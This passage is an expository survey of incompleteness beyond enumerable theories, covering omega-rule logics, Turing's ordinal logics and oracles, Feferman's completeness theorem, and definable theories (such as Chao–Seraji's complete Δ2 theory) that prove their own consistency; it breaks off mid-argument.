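Rosser (1937), in *Gödel Theorems for Non-Constructive Logics*, started from the logic of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, which has variables for sets as well as numbers, and added Peano's axioms. He then defined a series of logics that allow one use of the omega-rule, two uses, and so on into the infinite ordinals, with ordinary inferences in between. Under suitable assumptions about consistency, he showed that each of these logics leaves some sentence undecided, and that none of them can prove the formula that expresses its own consistency.

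The reason is easier to see in PA. Let PA[1] be PA with one layer of the omega-rule, so that the infinitely many premises must all be theorems of PA. In PA[2] the premises may be theorems of PA[1], and so on. PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, because a calculation confirms one of its instances. PA[1] proves every true Π2 sentence, because the instances of "for all x there is a y such that B(x, y)" are true Σ1 sentences, and one use of the rule combines their proofs. PA[1] also proves every true Σ3 sentence, since each follows from a true Π2 instance. Every further layer adds two quantifiers, so finitely many layers are enough to prove any given arithmetical truth.

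But the provability predicate becomes more complex at the same rate. A is provable in PA[1] if there is a formula B(x) such that PA proves B(n) for every n, and A follows in PA from "for all x, B(x)". This is a Σ3 condition. PA[1] proves every true Σ3 sentence, so whenever it proves A, it also proves "A is provable in PA[1]". This is D1, the first of the three derivability conditions behind Löb's theorem. For any given Σ3 sentence, PA proves that if the sentence is true, then PA[1] proves it, which yields D3. D2 holds as usual. Löb's proof therefore applies to PA[1], although no program can list its theorems, and PA[1] does not prove Con(PA[1]).

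PA[2] does prove Con(PA[1]), because it is a true Π3 sentence. PA[2] also proves the whole reflection schema for PA[1]. For each sentence A, it proves either A or the true Π3 sentence "A is not provable in PA[1]", and either one implies "if A is provable in PA[1], then A". An agent that reasons with n + 1 layers can therefore trust a successor that reasons with n layers, but not one that reasons with n + 1. As with enumerable theories, each successor's theory is weaker than its predecessor's.

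Rosser also considered the logic closed under the omega-rule, with no limit on its use. The language of *Principia* has variables for sets, so it can express provability in this logic, and Rosser found that the logic cannot prove its own consistency either. A logic that allows infinitely many applications of the rule may still not be closed under it. For example, if the proof of each A(n) needs n layers of applications, the proof of "for all x, A(x)" needs more than any finite number of layers.

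### Turing's ordinal logics

Turing (1938) extended theories without using infinite inferences. His Princeton dissertation, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, published as a paper the following year, begins with the observation that Gödel's theorem shows both that a system is incomplete and how to extend it. Someone who accepts PA has reason to accept Con(PA), which PA does not prove. Adding it gives a stronger theory with its own consistency statement. Let T(0) be PA, and let T(n + 1) be T(n) with Con(T(n)) as a new axiom. T(ω) combines the axioms of all these theories. It is still enumerable and consistent, so it does not prove Con(T(ω)), and adding that sentence gives T(ω + 1). Turing's version added sentences of the form "if A is provable, then A" at each step, but consistency statements are enough to show how the method works.

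Turing asked whether every true Π2 sentence would be provable at some ordinal. These sentences, which he called number-theoretic, have the form "for every x there is a y such that B(x, y)", where a program can check B. He showed that Fermat's last theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, both unproved at the time, can be put in this form.

Writing down Con(T(ω)) requires a formula that defines the axioms of T(ω), and this in turn requires a program that produces the theories T(0), T(1), T(2) and so on. Infinite ordinals therefore have to enter the construction through programs. Turing used a system of notations due to Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene. In the version that later logicians use, Kleene's O, the notations are numbers. As Frittaion (2021), in *Completeness of the primitive recursive ω-rule*, sets out:

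- The number 1 is the notation for 0.
- If a is a notation for some ordinal, then 2^a is a notation for the next one.
- If program e gives an output for every n, and these outputs are notations that form an increasing sequence, then 3·5^e is a notation for the limit of their ordinals.

Each finite ordinal has exactly one notation, but ω has infinitely many, because many different programs list increasing sequences of finite ordinals. Turing observed that all the notations for ω give theories with the same theorems. But the notations describe the axioms through different programs, so the consistency statements differ, and the theories at ω + 1 may prove different theorems.

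### Hiding a truth in a notation

Turing used this freedom to show that every true Π1 sentence is provable at ω + 1. The proof below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions*.

Let θ be the sentence "for all x, B(x)", where a program can check each instance. By a theorem of Kleene's, we can write a program e that can use its own code, and therefore the number L = 3·5^e, the intended notation for the limit of e's outputs. On input n, the program checks B(0) through B(n). If they all hold, it outputs the notation for n; otherwise it outputs 2^L, the intended notation for the successor of L's ordinal.

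If θ is true, e outputs the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on, so L is a notation for ω and 2^L is a notation for ω + 1.

If θ is false, e outputs 2^L for every input from the first counterexample onwards. T(L) combines the axioms of the theories for all of e's outputs, so it includes the axioms of T(2^L), and one of these is Con(T(L)). T(L) therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

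The reasoning for the false case can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if θ is false, then T(L) is inconsistent", which is equivalent to "if Con(T(L)), then θ". Since T(2^L) has Con(T(L)) as an axiom, it proves θ.

The derivation does not assume that θ is true. If θ is false, T(2^L) is inconsistent and therefore proves every sentence, including θ. Only the claim that L and 2^L are notations depends on the truth of θ. A program can construct 2^L from any Π1 sentence, but we need to know that the sentence is true before we can trust the theory that proves it.

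The proof doesn't use the infinitely many consistency statements below ω either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that a strange description of PA has the same effect. It defines the axioms by the formula "x is an axiom of PA, or x is the sentence '0 = 1' and θ has a counterexample". If θ is true, this formula picks out exactly the axioms of PA. But PA proves that if the theory described this way is consistent, then θ holds. One step, adding the consistency statement for this description to PA, is therefore enough to prove θ. Adding the ordinary Con(PA) is not enough to prove every true θ, even though both statements are about the same set of axioms.

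Turing wrote that his completeness theorem was "as usual" of "no value". It showed that a suitable ordinal logic could prove Fermat's last theorem, if Fermat's theorem was true, but anyone who accepted the notation would already be assuming that it was.

He had also hoped to classify theorems by depth, with deeper theorems requiring larger ordinals to prove. This requires that what a system proves depend only on the ordinal, not on the notation for it. Turing showed that, with almost any reasonable system of notations, a logic with this property cannot be complete. Suppose a sentence C first becomes provable at some sufficiently large ordinal γ. For any Π2 sentence A, a program can construct a notation that stands for γ if A is true and for a smaller ordinal if A is false. C is then provable with that notation exactly when A is true. A program that searched for proofs of C using these notations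 would therefore list all true Π2 sentences, which no program can do.

One way around this is to accept only the notations below one notation for a large ordinal. This restores the classification by depth, but Turing noted that a single system then contains everything provable with the accepted notations, and that system is incomplete by Gödel's theorem. *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) points out that logicians know many natural notation systems for fairly large ordinals but have no general account of what makes a notation system natural.

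### The oracle machine

In a short section of the same dissertation, Turing looked for a problem that is not number-theoretic in his sense. He imagined "some unspecified means of solving number theoretic problems; a kind of oracle", and specified only that it could not be a machine. He then described a machine that can consult the oracle. It mostly follows a finite table, like an ordinary Turing machine, but in one special state it submits a marked formula to the oracle, and its next state depends on whether the corresponding Π2 sentence is true. This oracle is more powerful than one that only decides whether programs halt.

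Turing's 1936 argument about ordinary machines also works for machines with an oracle. Suppose one of these machines could tell whether any given machine with the same oracle prints digits forever. Then we could build another machine with that oracle that lists all the machines that do, and prints as its nth digit the opposite of the nth machine's nth digit (every digit is 0 or 1). The new machine also prints forever, so it is the kth machine on the list for some k, and its kth digit would have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible. The argument doesn't depend on which questions the oracle answers, so for every oracle there is some question about the machines using it that none of them can answer.

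Emil Post developed the idea in papers of 1944 and 1948, and *The Incomputable Alan Turing* (2012) describes their importance. He compared problems by asking whether an oracle for one would let a machine solve the other. He also proved that a set is Σn+1 exactly when a program with an oracle for Σn questions can list its members. Provability in PA[1] is Σ3, and Turing's oracle, which decides Π2 questions, also decides Σ2 questions, so a program with this oracle can list the theorems of PA[1]. An agent that used the oracle to reason in PA[1] would still face the Löbian obstacle, because PA[1] meets the derivability conditions.

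### When a program must supply the premises

An infinite proof is more manageable if a program can generate it. The recursive omega-rule allows the inference to "for all x, A(x)" only if some program, given n, outputs a proof of A(n). That proof may also be infinite, in which case the output is a code for a program that generates it. Shoenfield proved in 1959 that, even with this restriction, PA with the omega-rule proves every true sentence of arithmetic. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, point out that Kurt Schütte had already shown this in 1956, in a German paper whose priority is still little known.

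No program can make the case distinctions in the completeness proof for the unrestricted rule. Schütte avoided them with a single procedure that works for true and false sentences alike. It builds a tree with a finite list of formulas at each node, read as "at least one of these is true". The list at the root contains only the sentence to be proved, rewritten so that negations apply only to equations. The program then extends each path of the tree by these rules:

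- If the list contains a true equation or a true negated equation, the path ends there.
- Otherwise, the program takes the first formula in the list that is neither an equation nor a negated one. If only equations and negated equations remain, all of them false, it repeats the list forever.
- It replaces "B or C" with both B and C.
- For "B and C" it creates two branches, one with B and one with C.
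- For "for all x, B(x)" it creates a branch for each number n, with B(n) in place of the universal formula.
- For "there is an x such that B(x)" it adds B(n) for the smallest n it has not yet tried, and moves the original formula to the end of the list.

Each list follows from the lists directly above it by a correct inference. So if every path ends, the tree is an omega-proof of the sentence at the root. If some path never ends, we can prove by induction on the length of formulas that every formula on it is false, including the sentence at the root. For example, if "there is an x such that B(x)" appears on an infinite path, then B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on all appear there too. These shorter formulas are false by the induction hypothesis, so the longer formula is false.

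The tree is therefore a proof exactly when the sentence is true. For example, it is easy to write a program that generates the tree for Con(PA). That tree is an omega-proof if PA is consistent, and otherwise it has a path that never ends.

Frittaion reports that Shoenfield bounded the length of these proofs by ω^ω. Schütte's tree gives a true sentence built up in n logical steps a proof of height less than ω·(n + 1), so every true sentence has a proof of height less than ω².

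### Feferman's completeness theorem

Turing expected his ordinal logics to prove every true Π2 sentence but could not show it, and in fact they do not. His method adds the reflection schema, "if A is provable in T(a), then A", at each step. By induction on the notations, every theory built this way is contained in PA plus all true Π1 sentences. Suppose this holds for T(a). If T(a) does not prove A, then "A is not provable in T(a)" is a true Π1 sentence, which implies the new axiom. If T(a) proves A, then PA plus the true Π1 sentences also proves A, and therefore the new axiom. Provability in PA plus the true Π1 sentences is Σ2, so this theory cannot prove every true Π2 sentence.

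Feferman (1962), in *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories*, obtained a much stronger result with a different kind of reflection, called uniform reflection. For a theory T, it contains the sentence "for all x, if A(x) is provable in T, then A(x)" for each formula A(x), where x stands for the same number in both places. In a theory with these sentences as axioms, we can infer "for all x, A(x)" from "each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is provable in T", which Weaver's machine could not do. Feferman proved that if we start from PA and keep adding uniform reflection along notations in O, every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some notation.

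His proof relies on Shoenfield's theorem. As *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) explains, iterated uniform reflection along a carefully chosen notation can simulate the recursive omega-rule. Feferman's construction of the notation was very intricate, but Pakhomov and colleagues give simpler proofs. One of them starts with Schütte's tree for a sentence φ and arranges its nodes in a line, with the premises of each inference before its conclusion. A program can do this so that the line is a well-order, meaning it has no infinite descending sequence, exactly when φ is true. Each node then has its own theory, consisting of PA and uniform reflection for the theories of all earlier nodes.

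The proof must show that, at every node, adding uniform reflection for the node's theory is enough to prove the node's list of formulas. Consider a node with "for all x, B(x)" in its list. Its premises, which have B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on in place of that formula, are at earlier nodes. Assume that the claim holds for those nodes. The current node's theory includes the reflection axioms that the earlier nodes need, so it proves every premise, and PA can verify that it does. Uniform reflection for this theory then yields the universal formula, as the omega-rule would.

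To complete the proof by ordinary induction, PA would have to prove that the nodes are well-ordered, which amounts to proving φ. Löb's theorem removes this requirement. Suppose PA proves that, for every x, if it is provable in PA that C holds for everything before x, then C(x) holds. Now assume that "for all x, C(x)" is provable in PA. Then for each x it is provable that C holds for everything before x, so C(x) holds. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if 'for all x, C(x)' is provable in PA, then for all x, C(x)". By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves "for all x, C(x)". Logicians call this reflexive induction. Here C(x) is the claim about node x, so PA proves the claim for every node, and φ follows from the claim at the root.

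Like Turing's trick, the argument works for any sentence φ, true or false. If φ is false, the nodes are not well-ordered and the theory that proves φ is unsound.

Feferman's construction needed ordinals up to ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov and colleagues lower this bound to ω^ω for notations in O and show that no smaller ordinal suffices. Every true Π2n+1 sentence is provable by stage ω^(n+1) + 1, which for n = 0 gives Turing's ω + 1. If we iterate reflection along any computable order, rather than only along notations in O, then ω^n + 1 is enough. This bound is also sharp, because for each n there is a true Π2n sentence that cannot be proved by iterating along any computable order of type ω^n or less. Notations need larger ordinals because they carry more information than an arbitrary computable order. In particular, each finite ordinal has only one notation, so the choice of notation cannot encode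 a truth.

All of these ordinals are far below ε₀, the ordinal in Gentzen's consistency proof for PA. Turing had noticed something similar in a simpler complete ordinal logic, where he found "small ordinals expressed in a very complex and artificial way" rather than large ordinals in simple notation. Pakhomov and colleagues note that, because of this low bound, we cannot measure a sentence's strength by the smallest ordinal at which it becomes provable. With natural notations, however, the number of iterations does reflect a theory's strength, and logicians use it as a measure.

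### Recognising the path

In all these methods, a program can carry out each step once it has a notation or a tree. It can list the theorems of T(a) for any notation a, and generate Schütte's tree for any sentence. But no program can pick out the notations and trees that lead only to truths. Each T(a) is enumerable and therefore incomplete. With uniform reflection, the theories for all notations in O together prove exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, but no program can list those notations.

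Turing proved that no program can list all of his ordinal notations. If a program could list them all, we could use it to construct a notation for the sum of their ordinals, which would be larger than any ordinal on the list.

Recognising the infinite proofs is just as difficult. Checking that each inference in a program-generated tree is correct requires quantifying only over numbers. But the tree must also be well-founded, meaning that it has no infinite path, and this condition quantifies over all infinite sequences of numbers. No formula of arithmetic can express this condition. If an arithmetical formula F(x) were true of exactly the codes of correct recursive omega-proofs, then "F holds of the code of Schütte's tree for A" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Therefore, no oracle for a single level of the arithmetical hierarchy can recognise these proofs.

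Frittaion shows that the set of codes for recursive omega-proofs is Π¹₁-complete. A Π¹₁ condition consists of "for all sets of numbers" or "for all infinite sequences of numbers", followed by an arithmetical formula. Completeness means that a program can convert every question of this form into a question about whether some code describes a correct proof. The difficulty of recognizing a correct proof does not depend on what it proves, because Frittaion's construction turns any number a into a candidate proof of the trivial sentence "for all x, x = x" that is correct exactly when a is a notation in O.

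Although every true sentence has a proof of height less than ω², some true sentences have no program-generated proof whose nodes are labelled with ordinal notations from a fixed computable system, with the labels getting smaller along every path. Such labels would make proofs easier to check. Ordinals cannot descend forever, so a correctly labelled tree must be well-founded, and checking the labels again involves only statements about numbers. But if every true sentence had such a proof, "some program generates a correctly labelled proof of A" would be an arithmetical definition of truth, which is impossible.

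A computable agent could accept only those trees that some fixed enumerable theory proves to be well-founded. If that theory is sound, the agent would accept no false sentences. But a program could list everything the agent accepts, so the agent would miss some true Π1 sentences. Alternatively, the agent could commit to one path through O, a chain of notations that includes one for every computable ordinal. Feferman showed that uniform reflection along some of these paths proves every arithmetical truth. However, *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths.

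Turing described this division in terms of two human faculties: intuition, the ability to make spontaneous judgements, and ingenuity, the ability to arrange propositions so that the necessary judgements are easy. A formal system reduces the need for intuition but, by Gödel's theorem, cannot eliminate it. With an ordinal logic, the only step that needs intuition is recognising that a formula is a notation for an ordinal. Feferman's theorem implies that a machine with an oracle for this step could settle every sentence of arithmetic by going through the notations in O and their proofs until it found a proof of the sentence or its negation. But Turing remarked that his argument about oracles also applies to an oracle that recognises ordinal notations, so a machine with such an oracle cannot determine which machines of its own kind go on printing forever.

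## 1960 to 2016: definable theories that no program can list

Turing's ordinal logics and Feferman's progressions approach arithmetical truth through theories that a program can list. No program can list certain other theories, but a formula of arithmetic can still define their axioms. One example is PA with all true Π1 sentences added as axioms. These theories can state their own consistency, unlike true arithmetic, which no formula defines. Whether they can prove it depends on how sound they are and on which formula is used to define their axioms.

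### Two descriptions of the same axioms

Even for PA, whether the theory proves "its" consistency depends on the formula used to define its axioms. The ordinary formula, Ax(x), expresses "x is an axiom of PA". Feferman (1960), in *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting*, found a Π1 formula, Ax*(x), that lets PA prove the corresponding consistency statement. In essence, Ax*(x) is "x is an axiom of PA, and the axioms of PA with codes up to x do not prove 0 = 1". Since PA is consistent, every axiom meets the extra condition, so Ax* and Ax pick out exactly the same sentences.

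PA proves that the theory described by Ax* is consistent. Suppose there were a proof of 0 = 1 from sentences that satisfy Ax*. The proof uses finitely many axioms, so one of them, a, has the largest code. Since a satisfies Ax*, the axioms with codes up to a do not prove 0 = 1. These include every axiom the proof uses, so the proof cannot exist.

The argument would also work for an inconsistent list of axioms. Ax* would then pick out only the axioms before the first contradiction, and PA would still prove that these are consistent. The proof therefore gives no reason to believe that PA itself is consistent. PA cannot prove that Ax and Ax* describe the same axioms, because it could then prove Con(PA).

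Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the derivability condition D3 fails. PA proves the consistency of each finite set of its own axioms, so it proves Ax*(a) for each particular axiom a. Therefore, whenever PA proves A, it also proves that A is provable from the axioms described by Ax*, which is condition D1. D2 holds for the usual reason. D3 must then fail, since otherwise PA would be inconsistent.

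Turing's completeness theorem relied on the opposite effect, using a description that makes the consistency statement stronger. In *My route to arithmetization*, Feferman recalls using his non-standard description to show that PA can interpret PA + ¬Con(PA). This means that some translation of sentences turns every theorem of PA + ¬Con(PA) into a theorem of PA.

For an enumerable theory, we can exclude such descriptions by requiring the description to be a Σ1 formula, and Gödel's second theorem then holds for every formula allowed. A theory that no program can list has no Σ1 description, so we cannot impose this requirement on it.

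### Theories found by trial and error

The simplest theories beyond the enumerable ones are those that a program can decide by trial and error. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold studied this kind of computation in 1965 papers. The program may revise its answer to a question finitely many times, and its last answer counts, although there is no signal that it is the last. For example, to decide whether program p runs forever, a program can answer "yes", simulate p, and change the answer to "no" if p halts. The sets that programs can decide in this way are called limit-computable, and they are exactly the Δ2 sets.

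Jeroslow (1975), in *Experimental logics and Δ⁰₂-theories*, applied the idea to theories. Godziszewski explains in *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge* that an experimental logic is a computable rule that determines, for each time t, which finite configurations count as justifications of which sentences. The rule may later reject a justification it once accepted. A sentence is recurring if the rule accepts a justification for it at infinitely many times, not necessarily the same one each time. It is stable if the rule accepts one particular justification for it at every time from some point onwards. The logic is convergent if every recurring sentence is stable.

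Petr Hájek left the justifications out of the definition in *Experimental logics and Π₃⁰ theories* (1977). He presented these logics as models of human reasoning in which people adopt some axioms and drop others over time. The recurring sentences of an experimental logic can form any Π₂ set, the stable sentences any Σ₂ set, and the theorems of a convergent logic any Δ₂ set.

Take PA with all true Π1 sentences as extra axioms. At time t, let the rule accept any proof that uses only the axioms of PA and Π1 sentences with no counterexample among the numbers up to t. If a proof uses only true Π1 sentences, the rule accepts it forever, so every theorem of the theory is stable. The rule eventually rejects any proof that uses a false Π1 sentence. But at every time t, there are false Π1 sentences whose counterexamples are all larger than t, and each of them, together with PA, proves 0 = 1. So 0 =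 1 is recurring but never stable, and this logic does not converge. Jeroslow's theorem implies that no other experimental logic for the same theory converges either.

### What a convergent theory leaves out

According to the theorem, any consistent extension of PA whose set of theorems is Δ2 fails to prove some true Π1 sentence. Kikuchi and Kurahashi (2017), in *Generalizations of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems for Σn-Definable Theories of Arithmetic*, give a short proof of a stronger result, which requires only that the set of theorems be Π2.

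Let T be such a theory. Since its set of theorems is Π2, there is a test with stages 0, 1, 2 and so on such that a sentence A is a theorem of T exactly when it passes every stage, where "A passes stage x" is a Σ1 formula. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence φ that PA proves equivalent to "φ fails at an earlier stage than not-φ does". Let ψ be the sentence "not-φ fails at an earlier stage than φ does, or at the same stage". Both φ and ψ are Σ2, and PA proves that they are not both true. Since T is consistent, φ and not-φ are not both theorems, so at least one of them fails at some stage. Therefore, either φ or ψ is true.

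Suppose T proves every true Π1 sentence. Then T also proves every true Σ2 sentence, because each follows from a true Π1 instance.

- If φ is true, T proves φ. But if φ is true, then φ fails the test, so T does not prove it.
- If ψ is true, T proves ψ and therefore not-φ. But if ψ is true, then not-φ fails the test, so T does not prove it.

Both cases are impossible, so T misses some true Π1 sentence.

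Hájek extended Jeroslow's theorem to higher levels of the arithmetical hierarchy, showing that a consistent extension of PA with a Δn+1 set of theorems cannot prove every true Πn sentence. Kikuchi and Kurahashi point out that his version requires PA to prove that the Σn+1 and Πn+1 definitions of the set agree, so it does not quite include Jeroslow's. For Πn+1 sets, Hájek needed an assumption stronger than consistency. He asked whether a consistent extension of PA with a Π3 set of theorems could prove every true Π2 sentence. The proof above works at every level, so the answer is no.

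The result does not extend to Σ2 sets of theorems. PA with all true Π1 sentences added has a Σ2 set of theorems and proves every true Π1 sentence. By Jeroslow's theorem, no program can find its theorems by trial and error. Godziszewski observes that adding only the Π1 sentences that PA leaves undecided gives the same theory. PA refutes every false Π1 sentence by calculation, so the undecided ones are all true. A program can settle any given Π1 sentence in the limit by answering "true" until it finds a counterexample, though no program can settle the theory's whole set of theorems this way. Godziszewski's conclusion that undecidable sentences are not learnable therefore goes too far.

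### Incompleteness without enumerability

Rosser proved in 1936 that every consistent enumerable extension of PA is incomplete. His result does not extend to all definable theories, because PA has extensions that are consistent, complete and Δ2. Two published papers had claimed otherwise, and Salehi and Seraji identify the errors. Q with all true Π1 sentences added as axioms proves every true Σ1 sentence by calculation and has the negation of every false one as an axiom, but one of the papers implied that this theory leaves some Σ1 sentence undecided.

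Incompleteness holds again under a stronger assumption of soundness. If an extension of PA is Σn+1-definable and Σn-sound, it leaves some Πn+1 sentence undecided. *Hierarchical incompleteness results for arithmetically definable extensions of fragments of arithmetic* credits this theorem to Kikuchi and Kurahashi and to Salehi and Seraji, who proved it independently. The case n = 0 is Rosser's theorem, because Σ0-soundness is equivalent to consistency for extensions of PA.

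Salehi and Seraji also consider n-consistency, which is ω-consistency restricted to Σn sentences. An n-consistent, Σn+1-definable extension of Q also leaves some Πn+1 sentence undecided. But when n is 3 or more, no program can take the formula defining such a theory and find an undecided Πn+1 sentence in every case, even with an oracle that answers all Σn questions. With an oracle one level higher, a program can find one by searching through all Πn+1 sentences. If we assume Σn-soundness instead of n-consistency, the proof shows how to write down an undecided sentence.

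### Why adding true axioms does not help

Let PA(Πn) be PA with all true Πn sentences added as axioms, for some n above 0. Provability in PA(Πn) is a Σn+1 property. In *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Σn-definable theories*, Chao and Seraji (2016) use known facts about PA(Πn) to show that it does not prove its own consistency.

PA proves "if A, then PA(Πn) proves A" for every Σn+1 sentence A, because a true Σn+1 sentence follows from a true Πn instance, which is an axiom of PA(Πn). Since provability in PA(Πn) is Σn+1, the derivability conditions follow as they did for PA with one layer of the omega-rule, and Löb's theorem applies.

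This argument does not cover definable theories that omit some true Πn sentences, because they may not satisfy D1. Chao and Seraji proved a general theorem that does cover them: if an extension T of PA is Σn+1-definable and Σn-sound, then T does not prove its own Σn-soundness. Kikuchi and Kurahashi proved this independently. When n = 0, the theorem is Gödel's second theorem. Jeroslow had already obtained a weaker result in 1975, about Σ2-soundness and certain Δ2-definable theories.

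The proof first uses a version of Craig's trick to replace the Σn+1 description of T's axioms with a Πn one. In the Σn+1 description, A is an axiom exactly when D(A, k) holds for some number k, where D is Πn. The proof replaces each axiom A with the sentences "A and k = k" for every such k, which leaves the theorems unchanged. A sentence of this form is a new axiom exactly when D(A, k) holds, so the new description is Πn.

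Let T* be T with all true Πn sentences added as axioms. T is Σn-sound exactly when T* is consistent, because the negation of a false Σn sentence is a true Πn sentence. So let Sound(T) be the sentence "T with all true Πn sentences is consistent". By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence γ that PA proves equivalent to Sound(T + ¬γ). Since T* + ¬γ is consistent exactly when T* does not prove γ, γ is Gödel's sentence for T*. The rest of the proof has three steps.

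1. T* does not prove γ. If it did, some number would code a proof of γ from axioms of T and true Πn sentences. The statement that it codes such a proof would be a true Πn sentence, and therefore an axiom of T*. T* would then prove that Sound(T + ¬γ) is false, which is equivalent to ¬γ. But T* is consistent.
2. T* proves "if Sound(T + γ), then γ". The sentence ¬γ is Σn+1, so T* proves "if ¬γ, then T* proves ¬γ", by the same argument as for PA(Πn). And if T* proves ¬γ, then Sound(T + γ) is false.
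3. T* proves "if Sound(T), then γ". PA proves that if T is Σn-sound, then so is T + γ or T + ¬γ, since otherwise we could combine two proofs into a proof of 0 = 1 from T and true Πn sentences. If T + γ is Σn-sound, γ follows by step 2. If T + ¬γ is Σn-sound, γ follows by its definition.

So if T proved Sound(T), T* would prove γ, which step 1 rules out.

*On Some Generalizations of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Suzuki and Yokoyama, 2026) gives a shorter proof, which it credits to an anonymous referee. Suppose T proves its own Σn-soundness. T's proof of this uses only finitely many axioms A1, ..., Ak, which we may assume include enough basic arithmetic. Let F be the finite theory whose axioms are A1, ..., Ak and the sentences "A1 is an axiom of T", ..., "Ak is an axiom of T". The added sentences are true and Πn, so F is part of T* and is consistent.

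But F proves its own consistency. If F were inconsistent, then A1, ..., Ak would prove "at least one of A1, ..., Ak is not an axiom of T". This is a Σn sentence, and T would prove it too, so by the Σn-soundness of T it would be true. But F proves that A1, ..., Ak are all axioms of T. This whole argument can be carried out in F, so F proves Con(F). Since F is finite, a program can list its theorems, so F's proof of Con(F) contradicts the ordinary form of Gödel's theorem.

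This proof shows why giving up enumerability does not help. T may have axioms that no program can list, but each proof in T uses only finitely many of them.

Neither proof needs all of PA. Chao and Seraji note that theirs also works in elementary arithmetic, where induction is limited to formulas with bounded quantifiers and exponentiation is always defined. But Suzuki and Yokoyama show that a weak theory may be unable to prove that Craig's trick preserves the theorems. It needs collection, the principle that if every x below some bound has a y with a given property, then there is a single bound below which every such x has a suitable y. PA proves collection for every formula.

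### Unsound theories and convenient descriptions

The theorem has a converse. If T is Σn+1-definable but not Σn-sound, then T proves its own soundness at every level under some Σn+1 description of its axioms. To construct this description, Kikuchi and Kurahashi take a false Σn sentence S that T proves and add the condition "and S is false" to any Σn+1 description of T's axioms. Since S is false, the new description picks out the same axioms. But T proves S, so T also proves that the theory described this way has no axioms and that its theorems are just the truths of pure logic. PA proves the soundness of pure logic at each level, and so does T.

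So if an extension of PA proves its own Σn-soundness under a Σn+1 description, we can conclude that it is not Σn-sound.

The theorem also applies to Feferman's description Ax*, which is Π1 and therefore also Σ2. Because PA is Σ1-sound, it cannot prove its own Σ1-soundness under any Σ2 description. Under Ax*, it proves only its own consistency, which is weaker than Σ1-soundness.

### A sound theory that proves its own consistency

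Even without a condition like the one in Ax*, a sound theory can prove its own consistency if no program can list its theorems. Suzuki and Yokoyama describe an example essentially due to Karl-Georg Niebergall. With PA as the base theory, let V be PA plus the single axiom Con(PA(Π1)), and let W be the set of sentences that both PA(Π1) and V prove. W contains PA, and all of W's theorems are true.

PA(Π1) and V each prove the other's consistency. Con(PA(Π1)) is an axiom of V. V is enumerable and consistent, so Con(V) is a true Π1 sentence and therefore an axiom of PA(Π1). PA proves that if W is inconsistent, then PA(Π1) and V are too. PA(Π1) and V therefore both prove Con(W), so Con(W) is a theorem of W.

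No program can list W's theorems. For any Π1 sentence A, V proves the sentence "A or Con(PA(Π1))". PA(Π1) also proves it if A is true. If A is false, PA(Π1) refutes A, so it could prove the sentence only by proving its own consistency, which it cannot do. So W proves "A or Con(PA(Π1))" exactly when A is true, and a program that listed W's theorems would let us list all true Π1 sentences, which no program can do.

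Löb's theorem does not apply to W because D1 fails. For example, W proves the sentence B, "Con(V) or Con(PA(Π1))", but does not prove that B is a theorem of W. If it did, V would prove that PA(Π1) proves B. V also proves that if Con(V) is false, PA(Π1) refutes Con(V). In that case PA(Π1) could combine this refutation with B to prove its own consistency. But V proves that PA(Π1) does not prove its own consistency, so V would prove Con(V), contrary to Gödel's theorem.

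So W proves its own consistency, but it has at least one theorem that it does not prove to be a theorem. It also omits the true sentence Con(V), because V does not prove Con(V). Since W is Σ2-definable and sound, it cannot prove its own Σ1-soundness.

### A complete theory that proves its own consistency

Chao and Seraji show that their theorem would fail if T only had to be Σn−1-sound. Their counterexample for n = 1 is a complete theory C, which we can build as follows.

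We use the method that extended PA + ¬Con(PA) to a complete theory, but start from PA and put Con(PA) first in the list of sentences. At each step, we add the next sentence if it is consistent with PA and the sentences already added; otherwise we add its negation. The resulting theory C decides every sentence, and it contains Con(PA) because PA + Con(PA) is consistent.

C is consistent. If a stage is consistent, so is the next one, since a consistent theory cannot refute both a sentence and its negation. A proof of 0 = 1 in C would use only finitely many axioms, so some stage would already contain them all.

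C is also limit-computable. No program can decide every step correctly without later revisions, because consistency is a Π1 property. But a program can provisionally add each sentence and search for contradictions. When it finds one, it replaces the most recent sentence responsible with its negation and reconsiders every later decision. Once the earlier decisions have settled, the program revises the next one at most once. The first k decisions together change at most 2^k − 1 times.

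We can describe C's axioms by the Σ2 formula "there is a sequence of correct decisions that leads to x". With this description, PA + Con(PA) proves that C is consistent. Con(PA) gives the consistency of the first stage, and induction gives the consistency of the later ones. Since C contains PA + Con(PA), C proves Con(C). The formula describes how we built C and does not include any condition designed to guarantee consistency.

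The order of the list matters. If ¬Con(PA) comes first, the resulting theory proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that the theory itself is inconsistent.

In 1975, Jeroslow had already given a Δ2 theory that proves its own consistency. Kaså's thesis on trial-and-error logics, *Truth and Proof in the Long Run*, evaluates the philosophical discussion about whether a mechanism could know its own consistency. Chao and Seraji's construction works at every level. If we start from PA(Πn−1) instead of PA and put its consistency statement first, we get a complete Δn+1 theory that is Σn−1-sound and proves its own Σn−1-soundness.

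C is a consistent extension of PA with a Δ2 set of theorems, so by Jeroslow's theorem some true Π1 sentence "for all x, B(x)" is not a theorem of C. Since C is complete, it proves the negation, which is a false Σ1 sentence. A program that checks B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on, and halts if it finds a counterexample, will run forever, but C proves that it halts. For each particular number n, C also proves that the program has not halted after n steps. The claim that the program halts therefore never leads to a contradiction, so the trial-and-error procedure never removes the claim.

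C also proves that it is unsound. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "C does not prove L". C decides L one way or the other:

- If C proves L, it also proves "C does not prove L". PA + Con(PA) proves that the construction decides every sentence, so C also proves "C proves not-L". C therefore proves that not-L is a false theorem of C.
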